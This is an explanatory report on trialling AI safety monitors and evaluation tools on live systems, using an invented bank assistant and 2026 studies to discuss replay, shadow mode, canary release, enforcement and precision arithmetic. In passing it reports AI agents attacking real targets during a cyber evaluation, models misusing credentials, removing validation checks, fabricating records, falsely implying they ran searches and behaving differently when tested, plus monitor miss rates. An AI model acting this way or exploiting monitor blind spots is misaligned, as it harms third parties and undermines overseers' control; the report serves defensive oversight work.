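# Trialling AI monitoring and evaluation tools on live systems

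## What is a live trial of an AI monitoring tool, and why run one?

In a live trial of an AI monitoring tool, an organisation attaches a tool of unknown reliability to an AI system that people already use and measures how well the tool works. Such tools look for unsafe behaviour, either by reading what an AI system receives and does or by probing it with tasks. Companies depend on these tools more as they give longer and more independent work to AI agents, which can act through files, programs and accounts as well as write text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Most of the evidence that monitoring tools work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with known answers. A live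 trial adds evidence from the traffic the tool would handle in practice.

### A bank's assistant and an untested monitor

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant, built on a large language model, that answers questions, looks up balances and can cancel a card or start a refund. The assistant is a *live system*, meaning an AI system already doing real work for users or inside an organisation. A supplier offers the bank a *monitor*, a tool that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions during use and flags or blocks what looks unsafe. This one looks for fraudsters who talk the assistant into disclosing someone else's account details, and for refunds that the assistant starts without grounds. It scores well on benchmarks, but nobody has run it on a bank's conversations. The supplier also sells an *evaluation tool*, which gives an AI system tasks or probes and scores how it behaves.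 The supplier's tool poses as a customer who has forgotten his password and tries, in many variations, to find out a stranger's balance.

The bank can begin with a *replay*, running the monitor on last month's recorded conversations, where it cannot affect current customers. In *shadow mode*, the monitor runs on live conversations and the bank records its verdicts but does not act on them. In *enforcing mode*, a verdict can alert staff, change a score or stop a refund. The bank can introduce enforcement gradually with a *canary release*, applying it to a small share of traffic, say one conversation in a hundred, before the rest. It should also have a *rollback* ready, a way to return the system to its state before the monitor or a new setting was switched on. The main design question of a trial is how much evidence to require before each step.

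Monitors also break. If the supplier's server stops responding, a *fail-open* design lets conversations continue unchecked, while a *fail-closed* design stops them, so a customer who has just lost a card gets no reply.

To measure how well the monitor works, the bank needs *ground truth*, the correct answers to compare with the monitor's results. Suppose compliance staff read 10,000 recorded conversations and find 20 unsafe ones. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly unsafe, is then 0.2%. The monitor flagged 16 of the 20 unsafe conversations and 100 of the 9,980 safe ones, 116 in total. Its *recall*, the share of truly unsafe cases that it flags, is 80%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags, is about 1%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe, is only about 14%, because there are far more safe conversations than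 unsafe ones.

Twenty unsafe conversations are not many to judge a tool by, so staff may add *planted cases*, unsafe examples they put into the stream to see whether the monitor catches them. Before the trial starts, the bank writes down a *stop rule*, a condition that ends or suspends the trial. For instance, the monitor might go back to shadow mode if it blocks more than fifty legitimate refunds in a day. *Containment* means limits on what a tool, a tested system or a tester can reach, change or take out during the trial. For example, the bank might let the supplier's engineers read flagged conversations on the bank's premises but not copy them. The bank might also run the trial in a *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which a regulator supervises a test and may ease some rules while it lasts.

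The case is invented, but Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe similar difficulties in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, using the example of a bank whose agents verify identities and pull credit histories for new clients. They argue that logging every model call and reasoning step becomes impractically expensive, and that the records are held by several companies that do not share them. Each flag then needs a human reviewer who knows the field well enough to tell a defensible judgement call from a discriminatory one.

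### Testing the system, watching it, and testing the monitor

Before release, the bank tests the assistant by asking for other people's balances and checking that it refuses. After release, the bank uses a monitor to look for conversations in which the assistant disclosed a balance anyway. A live trial runs on the released assistant but tests the monitor, measuring how many of these disclosures it catches and how many innocent conversations it flags.

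People confuse these activities partly because the instruments are the same, and partly because a monitor's output seems to describe only the AI system. If the bank's monitor raises no alarm for a month, the assistant may have behaved well or the monitor may have missed its misbehaviour, and the alarm log doesn't show which. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways the company measures its models: fixed test sets, observation during training and real work, and auditing agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three test the AI system rather than the monitors. OpenAI treats the quality of the monitors as a limitation, conceding that its observations depend on which failures the monitors can detect and that they may miss some.

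Anthropic has published an example of a company testing the monitor itself. Its coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked by default for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users grew tired of this and stopped reading closely what they approved. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists the tests Anthropic ran before making the classifier standard on several plans: attacks by its own staff and by outsiders, a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid participants, and a review of sessions from actual use. The company reports that auto mode did at least as well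 as manual review on everything it measured. This is the vendor's own account, and it compares auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison is sensible for this product, but a tool could do as well as such a user and still miss a good deal.

Independent tests of developers' monitors have barely begun. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that these monitors are often built from the developer's own models. They propose that outside evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent running out of control. Their first pilot, with OpenAI, is a step towards such an evaluation.

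### Tools that read and tools that act

A monitor in shadow mode only reads conversations that would have taken place anyway, so the main risks are its access to customers' private data and any load it puts on the system. An evaluation tool makes the system do things it would not otherwise have done. If the fake customer asks the bank's assistant to cancel a card and the assistant complies, somebody's card stops working, unless the bank has set up test accounts. A monitor can affect the system only through its verdicts, so ignoring them, as shadow mode does, makes it nearly harmless. Ignoring an evaluation tool's scores does not have the same effect, because the tool has already affected the system by the time it produces them. Planted cases fall somewhere between the two, because the monitor under test still only reads, but the assistant will respond to what the tester has put into the stream.

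An active test can affect people outside it. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to give them the tools a real attacker has, and that in a small number of runs they used it against real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and resumed most evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of the tests. The incident occurred during a test of AI models in an environment set up for testing, not a trial of a monitor. Using an active tool on a live system is riskier from the start, because the system already has whatever access its daily work requires.

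OpenAI uses active tools to search for failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary traffic or too serious to risk encountering there. Its auditing agents change a task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were in the way and fabricating replacement records. The seriousness of these failures is also a reason to keep the most aggressive tools away from live systems. An auditing agent that provoked the same behaviour in the bank's assistant would leave the bank with real misused credentials and false records.

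### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

Real traffic differs from test data, and the difference affects how well monitors work. Most monitors give each input a score and flag those that score above a threshold. The usual way to choose the threshold is to collect harmless prompts and set it so that only a tolerable share of them, say 5%, score above it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether that 5% rate holds for real users' prompts. They studied detectors that inspect a model's internal signals for signs of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to act against its safety training. They set thresholds using 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts that real people had typed to chatbots. One detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was monitoring.

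Resetting the threshold on real prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also showed that the detectors missed many attacks. Some detectors had a high AUROC, a common benchmark measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts across all thresholds, yet missed most attacks of a particular type at the threshold in use. The four models in the study are small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. The underlying problem should still occur, because a threshold set this way fits the prompts used to set it, and later customers may write different ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the same problem in a statistical alarm meant to detect changes in the data reaching a safety classifier. Under mixed production traffic, the alarm's false positives rose 5.4-fold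 unless it was recalibrated on representative data.

Evaluation tools have a similar problem, since a model may notice that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test requires respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in production, but a bank cannot tell from a test score how often its assistant will ignore a warning.

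Ground truth is also scarce. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, describes the lack of fully verifiable datasets as a central challenge. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels from two widely used harm tests by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm, so they counted attack prompts detected and made no claim about harm prevented. In live use, staff read only the conversations that the monitor flags, so they discover false alarms but not misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate the misses. The bank would have to pay staff to read conversations that are almost all ordinary.

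Unsafe cases are also rare, even for a company with heavy traffic. According to gu-log (2026), a website that relays Anthropic's results for auto mode, the company's classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them, about nine. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap between 17% and 5.7% does not reflect only the difference between real and synthetic cases. Nine misses are also too few to give a precise percentage.

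An outside test of auto mode found a far higher miss rate. According to the summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the product let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) in 128 scenarios built around routine server maintenance. The figure is second-hand, and an AI model did much of the labelling, with human checks, so it calls for caution. The scenarios also varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage an action could do, unlike a set of mishaps collected from real use. Still, if one product's miss rate can range from 5.7% to 81% depending on the cases chosen, a buyer learns little from any single figure unless those cases resemble the buyer's own.

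### What practitioners and governments know about these tools

The broadest survey of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. It reports on three virtual workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees. (These add up to 216, although the document elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The team also reviewed literature, starting with 23 papers and reaching 87 by following citations and taking suggestions from attendees.

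Participants described a lack of trusted standards or guidelines for monitoring methods and tools. They did not know of any vetted third-party tools, or where to look for them. One asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed at all and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" Rao and colleagues note that the market for such tools is growing quickly. They also record obstacles to checking whether a system still works as intended, including missing ground truth, the difficulty of noticing when performance drifts, and the lack of agreed baselines for measuring deviations. Participants also worried about privacy, asking how to review system logs without exposing the users whose words are in them. That concern applies equally to the most passive monitors. One participant complained that organisations can take months to approve even a field study exempt from the rules on human subjects, and anyone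 planning a live trial should expect a similar delay.

All of this evidence comes from people's accounts. The workshops were not recorded, the quotations come from notes, and nobody measured how well any tool performed. The literature review also stops at June 2025, before most of the incidents that have since made monitoring urgent.

Later assessments are no more reassuring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, defines monitorability as how well an observer can follow an AI system's behaviour, and judge whether it is doing its intended job, from evidence such as its actions and outputs. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood", and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reports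 from AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. These findings are about AI systems and don't directly measure how well any particular monitor works, but they suggest that a good trial result may not hold for long. If the bank replaces the model behind its assistant next spring, it will have to check again whether the monitor works.

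### The dilemma of proof and use

The only way to show that a monitor works on a live system is to run it on one. Curated prompts cannot substitute for the bank's customers, and no benchmark contains the bank's own rare failures. But an unproven monitor may block legitimate refunds or leak the conversations it reads. Its presence alone may also do harm, if staff become less careful because they believe it will catch problems.

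Declining the trial also carries a risk, because the assistant keeps running without the monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that in March 2026 exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An imperfect monitor might have shortened the exposure, but there is no way to know without a trial.

Replay and shadow mode ease the dilemma considerably, since both use real traffic and neither lets the tool's mistakes reach a customer. But a shadow trial cannot show whether staff will act on alerts or learn to ignore them, or how fraudsters will change their approach once the monitor starts blocking them. Enforcement answers those questions but makes others harder to answer because, as OpenAI points out, safeguards that block an action limit what anyone can learn about how the model would have behaved without them. For example, if the monitor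 stops a conversation halfway, the bank may never find out whether the customer was a fraudster.

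## How does a tool move from silent observation to the power to intervene?

A monitor can gain power over a live system in four stages: replay, shadow mode, canary release and full enforcing mode. At each stage the organisation risks more and learns something the previous stage could not show. Published evidence on how to take these steps is thin, consisting mainly of one large study of replay, a few shadow trials that developers ran on their own tools, and a small trial whose author wrote down the conditions for switching on before reading the results.

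### Replay: what old traffic predicts

Replaying old traffic through the monitor carries little risk for the bank. If the monitor flags one conversation in five, the bank can send the tool back to the supplier before any customer notices. It is harder to judge how well results on old traffic predict results on new traffic.

The best measurement comes from a test of AI models, not of monitors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts how an unreleased model will misbehave. The researchers drew on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from deployments of four GPT-5-series models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used a grading model to count twenty kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or false claims to have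 finished a task. After the release, they ran the same grading model on the new model's real traffic and compared the two sets of rates.

The simulation predicted the direction of change well. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were less accurate, generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

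To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The users' messages now matched those in deployment, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay environment and the real one. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Changes in what users wrote had a smaller effect. Still, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, which is a reason to replay recent traffic rather than a large old archive.

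A monitor is easier to replay than a model because it only has to read the conversation, not regenerate replies. This reduces the largest source of error in OpenAI's study, but some of it remains because a log differs slightly from what the monitor would receive live. The log may lack the result of a balance lookup, or it may include the end of a conversation that the monitor would have to judge halfway through. A monitor that reads the model's internal signals cannot run on a text log unless the bank runs the model again. The bank can adapt OpenAI's check by replaying a day that the monitor has already processed live in shadow mode and comparing the verdicts. If they differ by more than the monitor's own randomness would explain, the log is missing information or contains extra information.

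Other limits apply fully to monitors. OpenAI's study left out temporary chats, business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts describe only the remaining traffic. If the bank removes conversations with uploaded documents from its archive for privacy reasons, replay won't show how the monitor handles documents. Replay is also likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Replay also shows only the monitor's first verdict, not what would have happened next, such as a customer rephrasing a blocked question.

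The supplier's evaluation tool, which poses as a forgetful customer, can't use simple replay because it needs a system that responds to it. Williams and colleagues faced the same difficulty with coding agents, which call tools, edit files and depend on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on those systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so they had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulator had none of these aids, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of them, this rose to 49.5%, about as often as if the third model had guessed. The bank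 could build a similar imitation of its account system and test the fake customer on that first.

Before connecting the monitor to live traffic, the bank should confirm that it catches most of the known unsafe conversations in the archive and raises no more flags than the compliance staff can read. The bank should also write down the flag rate it expects in shadow mode. The replay in the earlier example produced 116 flags in 10,000 conversations. If the live monitor flags 600 in 10,000, or none, the bank knows, before anyone reviews the flags, that the traffic or the connection differs from the archive.

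### Shadow mode: live traffic without consequences

Medicine has an older version of this arrangement called a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a prediction model on the records of current patients without showing its output to the doctors and nurses who treat them. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. This reveals problems that archived records can hide. For instance, an archive may list a blood result under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the ward two hours later. In live use, a model that looked excellent on old records has to make predictions during those two hours without the result. Good results in a silent trial support showing the predictions to staff, but researchers need another trial to find out whether doing so helps patients.

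The hospital's record usually shows whether a patient developed an infection, whatever the model predicted, though early treatment can make this harder to tell. If the bank's assistant tells a stranger someone else's balance, the bank's record may look ordinary until the account holder complains, so the bank will know the truth about far fewer cases than the hospital will.

Shadow mode makes it easier to measure how often a monitor would wrongly refuse queries than to measure its recall. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any correct flags, so wrongful refusals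 would have made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same number as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is right only if hardly any of the flagged queries were harmful.

The system's computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous system's. A check that needed little computing power ran on all traffic and passed only about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needed more. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running one of its larger models, Claude Opus 4.0.

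A month of real traffic is much better evidence about wrongful refusals than a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the size of the improvement still depends on which baseline the developer chooses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased compute by 23.7%. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries in production, which would make the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer queries than the final one but used more compute.

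A shadow trial can produce an impressive result while leaving recall almost unmeasured, as happened with a monitor called Nous. Nous checks an AI agent's actions with fixed rules and a language model. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) ran it for more than 11 days alongside an existing rule-based monitor in a production system with several agents. The two monitors agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the old rules had passed, and it would have blocked four that the rules had correctly allowed. Those 161 calls were the only disagreements, so Nous apparently caught everything the old rules caught.

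High agreement is easy to reach when unsafe calls are rare, because even a monitor that passed everything would agree with the old rules on nearly every call. Agreement also doesn't reveal unsafe calls that both monitors missed. There is reason to suspect such misses, because Nous had stopped only 4 of 27 attacks (14.8%) in an offline test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads.

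The 157 extra detections are more informative, but Zhang, who developed Nous, reviewed only a sample of them and knew what Nous had decided. In most cases, an agent read something and then sent it to a recipient the owner had no reason to trust. The four wrong blocks followed the same pattern, except that the recipient was a legitimate internal address. A correct flag and a wrong one could therefore look very similar, and telling them apart depended on the reviewer's judgement of the recipient. If only half of the 157 were unsafe, Nous would have made more than 80 wrong blocks, not four. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge the risk of bias and call the results case-level observations. They nevertheless made Nous the primary monitor after the trial, and report no regressions since.

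The bank can easily avoid this problem by mixing flagged conversations with unflagged ones and giving them to reviewers without the monitor's verdicts. It also needs a rule for emergencies. Someone who reads the shadow log may find a fraud in progress, and few banks would let it continue just to protect the trial's results. Staff can step in, provided that they record the case as an exception and don't count their intervention as the monitor's.

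### Conditions fixed before anyone reads the results

The people who decide whether a monitor is ready often built it themselves. They want it to succeed, and most results leave some room for interpretation. Experimental scientists reduce that room through *pre-registration*, which means writing down their hypotheses and method of analysis before seeing the data.

OpenAI's replay study shows why it matters to register tests before seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and revised them in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. One registered test compared the simulation with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, which could have been presented as a success.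 But the registered score averaged the errors over all categories, and on that score the simulation was no better (p = 0.66). A second test, against the difficult prompts, favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but the team does not call that result confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to the decision to switch on a monitor. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents whose tasks include writing digests and analyses. An earlier study of the system found that people reading its output caught about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests raised no alarm. Wu built a monitor, which the paper calls an observer, to take over part of that reading. It looks for errors that reappear as fluent, believable text. In one past incident, the system received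 an error page and turned it into an analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist.

The observer first checks each text against five fixed rules, which look for faults seen in past incidents, such as error codes in the middle of an article or the same filler phrase used three times. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. A program then searches the text for each quotation and discards any it cannot find. If none remain, the model's finding is dismissed. Wu added this safeguard after the observer reported that a text was cut off when the observer had read only part of it.

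For ground truth, Wu used reports on 24 past incidents. Sixteen were out of the observer's reach because the failure had left no text for it to read, for example when a program died silently. Three were fully within reach and five partly. In offline tests, the rules flagged all six texts from known failures, which was almost guaranteed because Wu had derived the rules from those incidents. They flagged none of four sound texts, but also none of four texts with kinds of fabrication that no rule covered. These four misses matter because the language model, in its normal setting, reads only what the rules pass on and would never have received those texts.

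Wu also disabled each rule in turn to confirm that the failure it was meant to catch then went undetected. The same system had once run 67 checks on empty input for months without anyone noticing.

Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for switching the observer on:

- No systematic false alarm remained unfixed.
- The observer had caught at least one real failure, or had raised no alarms at all.
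- A day without alarms cost almost nothing in calls to a language model.

The first shadow run revealed a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The rule against repeated phrases flagged star ratings, which about ten sources repeat for good reason. Wu fixed the rule that day. The registered shadow period then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, and the observer raised no alarms. On 24 July Wu checked the three conditions, found they held, and decided to switch on the observer's power to intervene.

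A disconnected monitor would also have met these conditions, since it would raise no false alarms, have a clean record and cost nothing. Wu argues that a monitor which never fires adds no noise when switched on, and that waiting indefinitely for a first catch is also a bias. That is a fair argument about noise, but it gives no reason to think that the monitor works, and the bank should want evidence of that before relying on it. The bank could get this evidence by planting a test case and checking that it is flagged at the end of the process.

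### Canary release: real consequences for a few

Wu's observer went straight from shadow mode to enforcing mode, which was reasonable for one small system whose observer runs once a day. A bank with many customers can first give its monitor the power to block refunds in 1% of conversations.

If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations in a month, 1,000 fall into the canary group. At the rates from the earlier example, about two of these will be unsafe, and the monitor will wrongly flag about ten others. Two unsafe conversations are far too few for the bank to estimate recall well, but staff can learn a good deal from the ten wrongful blocks. They can find out whether the customers understood the message, called the branch or gave up, and how long a reviewer took to release the refund.

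During the canary, the monitor can also stay in shadow mode for the other 99% of conversations, where it will flag roughly 1,150 without blocking them. If the bank assigns accounts to the two groups at random, it can compare similar flagged conversations with and without a block. No other stage allows this comparison, and it is no longer possible once enforcement covers everyone. The bank can see how many unblocked refunds later turn out to be fraudulent, and how many blocked customers come back and prove who they are.

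If the bank randomly selects the 1% by conversation, a fraudster whom the monitor blocks can start a new conversation, which will almost certainly fall outside the canary group. Selecting by account prevents this, because every attempt on one account gets the same treatment. It also keeps honest customers from having a refund blocked one day and approved the next for no reason they can see.

The bank should widen the canary only if wrongful blocks stay near the rate seen in shadow mode and staff clear alerts as fast as they arrive. It should also carry out the rollback at least once before widening, since an untested rollback may fail when it is needed. Keeping the canary small also limits the harm from faults in the monitoring software, which can cause outages. At this stage, an outage would reach one account in a hundred.

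### Enforcing mode, and a switch that was not connected

Wu first found that the setting meant to switch the observer from shadow mode to enforcing mode had no effect, because it was in a file that the observer's launcher never read. The observer had run in shadow mode only because that was the default. If Wu had changed the setting without checking, the observer would have stayed in shadow mode, and any later report on its enforcement would have described enforcement that never happened.

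After the repair, a different fault had the same effect for a day. The program added the observer's verdicts to its list of problems only after assembling the text it used to calculate quality scores. The reports labelled the verdicts as affecting the scores, but the scores did not change. An audit found the fault on the first day. A planted case would probably have exposed it too, if someone had checked the score as well as the flag.

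Enforcement in this trial was mild, since a verdict could lower a quality score and alert a person but could not block anything. Wu planned to observe 14 days but obtained 12, because the rules excluded the first day and the computer was off on the last. The observer issued no verdicts during those 12 days. With no flags, precision is zero divided by zero, so Wu reports it as undefined. Wu had written in the analysis plan that a quiet period counts as absence of evidence, which ruled out claiming that the observer had made no mistakes.

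The paper is slightly inconsistent about when Wu fixed that plan. The abstract places it before the enforcing period began, but the date in the text is 31 July, a few days after it began. According to Wu, nobody had read the data by then, so the plan still served its main purpose.

By 5 October, Wu had counted another 56 daily records in enforcing mode, again without a verdict. Wu thinks that improvements made after the earlier incidents reduced the number of failures, but two findings suggest that the observer was also missing some. On 18 August, a person reading a routine report noticed two false claims about the reliability of sources, both of the kind that the observer was meant to catch. No rule covered them, so Wu added a sixth. Then, on 28 September, an audit found that for any source that ran more than once a day, the observer had been reading only the last section. This fault predated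 the trial, and it meant that the observer could not have flagged anything in the earlier sections.

The observer had produced ten silent failures of its own by the end of the study. Wu published them as a log, which may be the most useful part of the paper for anyone planning a trial. Four of the ten left the observer idle or cut off from the people it served. These were the unconnected switch, the verdicts that arrived too late to count, a wrong file path that had it scanning three disabled jobs for five days, and a script that would have reported success on a day when the observer's report was lost. Another four corrupted the evidence, or would have. Test runs wrote invented failures into the real history for about two months, and previews saved their scores as though they were real. A third attached the language model's confidence that a text was sound to a report that the text was faulty.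 A fourth would have recorded a day of total failure as free of problems. The remaining two were false reports of faults, one about the text that was not cut off and one, made twice, about a mechanism that prevents duplicates.

The observer's ordinary operation caught none of the ten faults. People found them by reading its output sceptically, auditing its code and checking the switch before using it. The trial shows that a monitor can be broken in several ways at once while every report about it looks normal. The main reason to trust the log is that it is so unflattering. The operator and an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, built the observer, labelled the incidents and drafted the paper together, with no independent labeller and no peer review. The trial also covers only one small system and can't show how often such faults occur elsewhere.

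The bank's monitor would do more than lower a score, so the bank has to consider what happens after a wrong verdict. The auto mode classifier in Claude Code shows how design can reduce the damage. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, and Anthropic says that a wrongful block usually leads to one extra attempt. The classifier also works in two steps. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to err on the side of blocking, would by itself have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions by the company's own staff. A slower second check reconsiders only what the filter has flagged. It reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on real overstepping from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic decided how much safety to give up for fewer interruptions, and the bank will have to do the same when it sets its own threshold.

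The bank can expand the monitor's powers by type of action as well as by share of traffic. At first the monitor might only alert staff. Later it might hold a refund for ten minutes so that someone can check it, and only after that refuse one. Card cancellations could stay outside its control for longer, since a customer abroad without a card is worse off than one whose refund arrives late.

### Switching on too early, or never

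Both errors have a cost, and the earlier example is enough for a rough comparison. Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Let *V* be the value of stopping one unsafe conversation and *C* the cost of blocking one safe conversation. Enforcement does more good than harm if

*p* × *r* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

In 10,000 conversations the bank's monitor catches 16 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 100. Blocking flagged conversations is therefore justified if preventing one fraud does more good than about six wrongful blocks do harm. For a large refund it probably does. For a balance enquiry that a customer can repeat by telephone, the answer depends on how much harm the disclosure would do. The monitor's precision of 14% does not by itself rule out blocking in either case. If the monitor only alerts a member of staff, who spends two minutes on each alert, *C*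 is small, so the bank can justify alerts on much weaker evidence than blocks.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and 20 unsafe conversations are too few for a reliable estimate of recall. It also leaves out the harm from staff growing careless once the monitor is on. Wu kept reading the system's output every week after switching the observer on, and a person noticed the false claims in August. If Wu had replaced human readers with the observer, those claims might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

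Every month the monitor stays in shadow mode, the bank records frauds it could have stopped, and the supplier's tool reads private conversations without benefiting the people in them. The evidence also becomes outdated as customers, fraudsters and the assistant change. Shadow mode still feels safer because no customer can blame the monitor for anything. Wu reports seeing both errors in the same system, where one supposedly verified mechanism did nothing and some useful defences never left shadow mode because their operators were cautious.

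Which error is worse depends on the consequences of a verdict. If a verdict is mild and one setting reverses it, as in Wu's trial, perfect evidence is not worth the delay. If a verdict can leave someone without money, the bank should wait for a blind review of the flags and a canary whose results it understands. Either way, it should first see a planted case produce the intended consequence. It should also set an end date for shadow mode at the start. On that date it can switch the monitor on, extend the trial to answer a question it has written down, or remove the monitor.

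## How much can a trial of a given size prove?

A month of shadow mode can measure a monitor's false alarms accurately and still reveal little about the unsafe cases it misses, because safe cases far outnumber unsafe ones. The bank, with one unsafe conversation in 500, has a mild version of this problem. Suppose instead that a software company runs a coding agent that handles 200,000 sessions a day, where a session is one continuous piece of work for one user. In a 30-day trial, the monitor reads six million sessions. Assume that 1 in 100,000 is unsafe, that the monitor's recall is 90% and that its false positive rate is 0.1%. The last two figures are optimistic, since Anthropic's classifier for auto mode did worse on both with real actions.

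### Precision when unsafe sessions are rare

Sixty of the six million sessions are unsafe. The monitor flags 54 of them and misses six. It also flags 0.1% of the safe sessions, which adds about 6,000 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 54 divided by 6,054, or about 0.9%.

In general, with *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

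In the example, *p* × *r* is 0.000009 and (1 − *p*) × *f* is about 0.001, so almost all alarms are false. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1%, while a false positive rate ten times lower would raise it to about 8%. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

The monitor raises about 202 alarms a day, of which fewer than two are genuine. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 17 hours a day, enough to occupy three people. Two-minute reviews would take about 7 hours a day, and fifteen-minute reviews, which are plausible for long coding sessions, would take about 50. With five-minute reviews, reviewers work for roughly nine hours for each unsafe session they find.

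If reviewers wrongly call even 1% of the false alarms unsafe, they add 60 mistaken catches to the 54 real ones, which roughly doubles the measured precision. The company can correct most of this error by having a second person read every session that the first person called unsafe, since there are only a hundred or so. Reading a random sample of alarms saves time but gives a rougher estimate. A sample of 1,000 would contain about nine genuine alarms, and a count of nine is compatible with a precision anywhere from 0.4% to 1.7%.

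### The share of false alarms in a published audit

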